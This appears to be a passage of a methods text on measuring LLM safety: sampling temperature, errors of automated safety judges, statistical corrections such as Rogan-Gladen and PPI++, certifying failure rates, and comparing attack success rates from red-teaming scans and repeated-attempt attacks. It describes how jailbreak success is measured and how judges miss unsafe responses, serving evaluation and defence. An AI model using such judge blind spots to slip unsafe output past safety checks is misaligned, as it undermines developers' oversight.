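A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a list of probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so researchers often use this setting to make results repeatable. Garg and colleagues used temperature zero and collected one response per prompt and cue.

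Even at temperature zero, a model may not give the same response to the same prompt every time. Small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can change which token ranks first, and every later token depends on that one. Messing cites a study in which such differences made accuracy vary between runs, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

Even if a model's responses at temperature zero were perfectly repeatable, they would hide the uncertainty that remains in its token probabilities. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of beginning an unsafe answer on each of 100 prompts, and its first token determines whether the answer is unsafe. At temperature zero, it gives no unsafe responses. At a temperature of 1, it gives about 10, and users who keep asking will eventually get one. A test at temperature zero is informative about a service that runs at that setting,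 but it can badly understate the risk at another setting.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In his example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. With normal sampling, the total variance is 1/4, of which 1/12 is between questions and 1/6 is within them. Averaging repeated answers to each question can remove the within-question part. At temperature zero, the model always succeeds on questions where its chance was above 50% and always fails on the rest. The total variance is still 1/4, but all of it is now between questions, so repeated answers don't reduce it.

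Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the model's chances of passing each question are spread evenly from one third to 100%, the true average is 67%, but the score at temperature zero is 75%. Averaging several answers per question at the temperature users will encounter avoids this bias and still reduces the noise.

Wang adds that fixing the random seed or lowering the temperature gives stable results only if the model stays exactly the same. After a small update, some answers will flip in either direction even if the model is equally safe overall. A comparison of the two versions at temperature zero will count those flips as discordant pairs.

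## What if the judge mislabels responses?

A judge's strictness cancels out in a comparison only if the judge makes the same errors on both models' responses. Otherwise, two equally safe models can appear to differ.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

Sensitivity and specificity describe a judge's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge flags as unsafe. *Specificity* is the share of truly safe responses that it passes, and one minus specificity is the false-flag rate. A response is truly safe or unsafe if careful human readers label it that way using the study's definition of an unsafe response, so nobody can measure a judge's errors without such a definition.

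If the true unsafe rate is p, the judge's flags come partly from unsafe responses that it catches and partly from safe ones that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + false-flag rate × (1 − p)

Suppose a model responds unsafely to 10% of prompts, and the judge flags 90% of the unsafe responses and 2% of the safe ones. The observed unsafe rate is then 9% + 1.8% = 10.8%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two errors cancel out at only one true rate. That rate is the false-flag rate divided by the sum of the false-flag and miss rates. With a 2% false-flag rate and a 10% miss rate, it is 2 ÷ (2 + 10), or 16.7%. The judge overstates rates below this and understates rates above it, so it will usually make a well-defended model look worse than it is. Even a perfectly safe model would have an observed rate of about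 2%, and testing more prompts would not bring that below a 1% limit.

### A difference that isn't there

Now suppose that A and B are both truly unsafe on 10% of prompts, and the judge catches 90% of the unsafe responses from each. It wrongly flags 2% of A's safe responses but 8% of B's, perhaps because B explains the danger at length before declining. A's observed rate is 9% + 1.8% = 10.8%, while B's is 9% + 7.2% = 16.2%.

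With 1,000 separate prompts per model, the two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.0004, and the interval for the gap runs from 2.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The true gap is zero. More prompts only make this worse:

| Prompts per model | p-value for 10.8% against 16.2% | Chance of a significant result at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 94% |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻²⁷ | nearly 100% |

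The test shows that the judge flags B more often, but it doesn't show that B is less safe. Giving both models the same prompts wouldn't help, because the error is in the labels.

### Equal and unequal errors

If the judge has the same sensitivity and false-flag rate for both models, then

observed gap = (sensitivity − false-flag rate) × true gap

The bracketed term is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe responses equally often. If the judge has the same error rates for both models, its errors therefore shrink the difference between them in percentage points, unless J is negative because the judge flags safe responses more often than unsafe ones. Such errors don't create a difference between equally safe models.

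Labeling errors make real differences harder to detect. In the original example, the true unsafe rates are 12% and 24%. If the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-flag rate, the observed rates would be 15.2% and 25.4%. With 100 separate prompts per model, the p-value would rise from 0.027 to about 0.07.

Labelling errors also weaken a paired test, because they turn agreements into discordant pairs. If the judge errs independently on each response, the discordant counts of 2 and 14 become roughly 6 and 16 on average, and McNemar's statistic falls from 9.0 to about 4.6.

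Judge errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between systems, and the judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system.

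In earlier work, two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response, but rarely made this error with other models. Hiding the model's name from the judge can't prevent this, because the difference is in the responses themselves.

### How much does the choice of judge matter?

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, compared two ways of judging the same responses. They used Garak, an open-source program that sends a model many types of attack and reports a success rate for each. They ran 25 attack categories against three models, three times each at temperature zero, and collected about 23,000 responses. They labelled every response twice, once with Garak's own evaluators, most of which match keywords or other fixed patterns, and once with a language model, Grok-4.1.

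The two sets of labels disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in 6 of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97%. The 97% is too high to be random error, since two judges that tossed coins would disagree about half the time. The evaluators in that category probably define success in nearly opposite ways.

To find out which labels were better, Erez and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, check the responses in the 22 unstable categories. Grok-4.1 agreed with it 89% of the time and Garak's evaluators 72%, although Garak's evaluators agreed with it more often than Grok-4.1 did in four categories. These rates only measure agreement with a third model, and the only human check was by the paper's first author, who labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them (Wilson interval 89% to 96%).

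The paper estimates that the choice of evaluator can move a success rate by up to 33 points in either direction. It calculates this range as the success rate plus or minus the share of labels on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagree, which assumes that all the disagreements could shift the rate in the same direction. The range is closer to a worst case than to a confidence interval, and collecting more responses won't narrow it.

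Beyer and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared two common safety judges on 5.3 million responses. The difference between the judges' success rates varied by up to 24% across four models, even though all four derived from the same one. They recommend checking about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defence. This check would catch a badly broken judge but could easily miss the errors in the A and B example. With 100 safe responses from each model, the expected numbers of false flags are 2 and 8, which gives p = 0.052.

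*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four openly available models under several attacks. In a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy varied by model and attack and was often close to chance. But people labelled only responses that one automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result therefore describes accuracy on difficult cases, not overall accuracy.

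The same restriction limits the study's correction, which multiplies the observed rate by the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In the A and B example, that share is 83% for A and 56% for B, and both corrected rates are 9%. The correction removes the false difference but can't account for the unsafe responses that the judge missed.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a fuller correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the equation for the observed rate:

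true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

For A this is (10.8 − 2) ÷ 0.88 = 10%, and for B it is (16.2 − 8) ÷ 0.82 = 10%. The formula recovers both true rates exactly because the example supplies the judge's true error rates. In practice, researchers have to estimate them from human labels, which adds uncertainty. With r for the observed rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-flag rate, the variance that Lee and colleagues use is

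[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] ÷ (s − f)²

where n is the number of judge-labelled responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of truly safe and truly unsafe responses in the human-labelled sample. More judge labels shrink only the first term. The division by (s − f)², which is J², makes the correction very unstable when the judge is poor.

Suppose people label a further 200 responses from each model, of which 20 are unsafe and 180 safe. The table compares the available estimates of the gap between B and A, in percentage points:

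| Method | Expected gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with A's error rates used for both | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with separate error rates | 0 | 3.3 |
| Human labels only | 0 | 3.0 |
| PPI++, separately for each model | 0 | 2.1 |

Checking the judge on A alone enlarges the false gap, because the correction divides the gap by 0.88 without removing its cause. Using separate error rates for A and B removes the bias, but the corrected estimate of the gap is then less precise than one that ignores the judge's labels. Those labels lower the standard error for A from 2.1 points to 1.7 but raise it for B from 2.1 to 2.8.

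PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same data. It starts from the unsafe rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the human-labelled sample)

The weight λ is small when the judge is poor, so the estimate then relies mostly on the human labels. Lee and colleagues object that PPI++ can be biased if the human-labelled sample has a different mix of responses from the test set, whereas Rogan-Gladen remains valid as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. This objection mostly doesn't apply when people can label a random sample of the responses under test, and PPI++ is then the better choice.

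### A correction that reversed the result

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested these methods on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark whose correct answers are known. He compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. The figures are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
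| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge scored the better model well below the other, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. The separate correction gave an interval too wide to use. PPI++ correctly ranked the better model higher but overstated the difference, and its interval did not contain the true value.

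Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with intervals. A clear difference is a good reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but failing to find one doesn't justify sharing them. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates still produced a significant gap between two almost equal models.

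These are accuracy results, and safety judges may behave differently, but the arithmetic is the same. Safety tests are also harder to check because unsafe responses can be rare. If a model is unsafe on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 200 responses will contain about two unsafe ones, far too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

Labelling more of the flagged responses helps, as long as people also label some unflagged ones and the analyst weights the two groups by their true shares. For B, 90 of the 162 flagged responses and 10 of the 838 unflagged ones are unsafe, which gives the correct total of 100. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict. A second automated judge, like the one Garg and colleagues used as a check, can expose unstable labels, but two judges may make the same mistakes.

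### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect judge

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that a model's unsafe rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this that combines a small human-labelled set with a large judge-labelled one. The null hypothesis is that the true rate is at or above the limit, so rejecting it certifies the model.

The test first converts the limit into the rate the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit. For a limit of 15%, that is 2% + 0.88 × 15% = 15.2% for A and 8% + 0.82 × 15% = 20.3% for B. The test then lowers each figure by 1.645 standard errors, which include the uncertainty about the judge. With 1,000 judge labels and 200 human labels per model, the cut-offs are 12.3% for A and 16.4% for B. Both models pass, though B's observed rate of 16.2% is only just below its cut-off. A developer who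 compared that rate directly with the 15% limit would have failed B, even though its true rate is 10%.

Feng and colleagues also derive when adding the judge's labels gives their test more power than using the human labels alone. If the judge-labelled set is large and the true rate is close to the limit, the condition simplifies to a squared correlation above 0.5 between the judge's labels and the true ones. At a true rate of 10%, the squared correlation is 0.72 for A and 0.45 for B, so for B their test would have less power than the human labels alone. The test also loses power because the judge's error rates have to be estimated. They call this loss the "oracle gap", and only more human labels or reliable prior knowledge of the judge can narrow it. In their experiments, prediction-powered methods usually had more power than their test, but they defend the test because it shows what kind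 of errors the judge makes.

The theorem is weaker than the abstract's claim of finite-sample control over false certification. It limits the error rate to the chosen level plus terms that shrink as the sample sizes grow. One of those sizes is the number of human-labelled failures, so the extra terms matter most when failures are rare.

The formula also shares the weakness of the Wald interval. If the judge labels every response in a small human-labelled set correctly, its estimated error rates and their estimated uncertainty are both zero. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may not hold when failures are rare and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds instead. Their main simulation uses a 25% limit, far above what most developers would accept for serious harms.

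### When are attack success rates comparable?

Two attack success rates may not be comparable even if the judge labels every response correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing them. *Conceptual coherence* requires the two rates to estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. *Measurement validity* requires each rate to measure its quantity well. A confidence interval describes only sampling error, so it can't establish either condition.

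A published study reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an established one. The researchers had judged one final response per prompt for the established method, but for the new one they had collected 392 responses per prompt and judged the one an automated scorer picked as most promising. If each response to a prompt has a 1% chance of being unsafe, at least one of 392 will be unsafe 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore can't show which method is more effective.

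Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the study on 100 prompts. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% under most generation settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. The average did not show this change in how the risk was spread across prompts. For example, a model that always fails on the same 12 of 100 prompts, and never on the others, will fail at least once in ten responses on 12% of prompts. If each response to every prompt instead has a 12% chance of failure, that rate is about 72%.

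The rate over many attempts suits a persistent attacker, and the single-response rate suits a user who asks once. A comparison needs the same number of attempts on both sides. Beyer and colleagues warn that repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to mislabel a response. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses and its errors are independent, a prompt that never draws an unsafe response has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once in 50 attempts.

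Poorly chosen prompts can also make a measurement invalid, even if the judge labels every response exactly as instructed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from another study, which had reported success rates above 80% in that category for two models. They judged that answering would clearly violate the developer's policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many of the reported "successes" may therefore have been acceptable answers.
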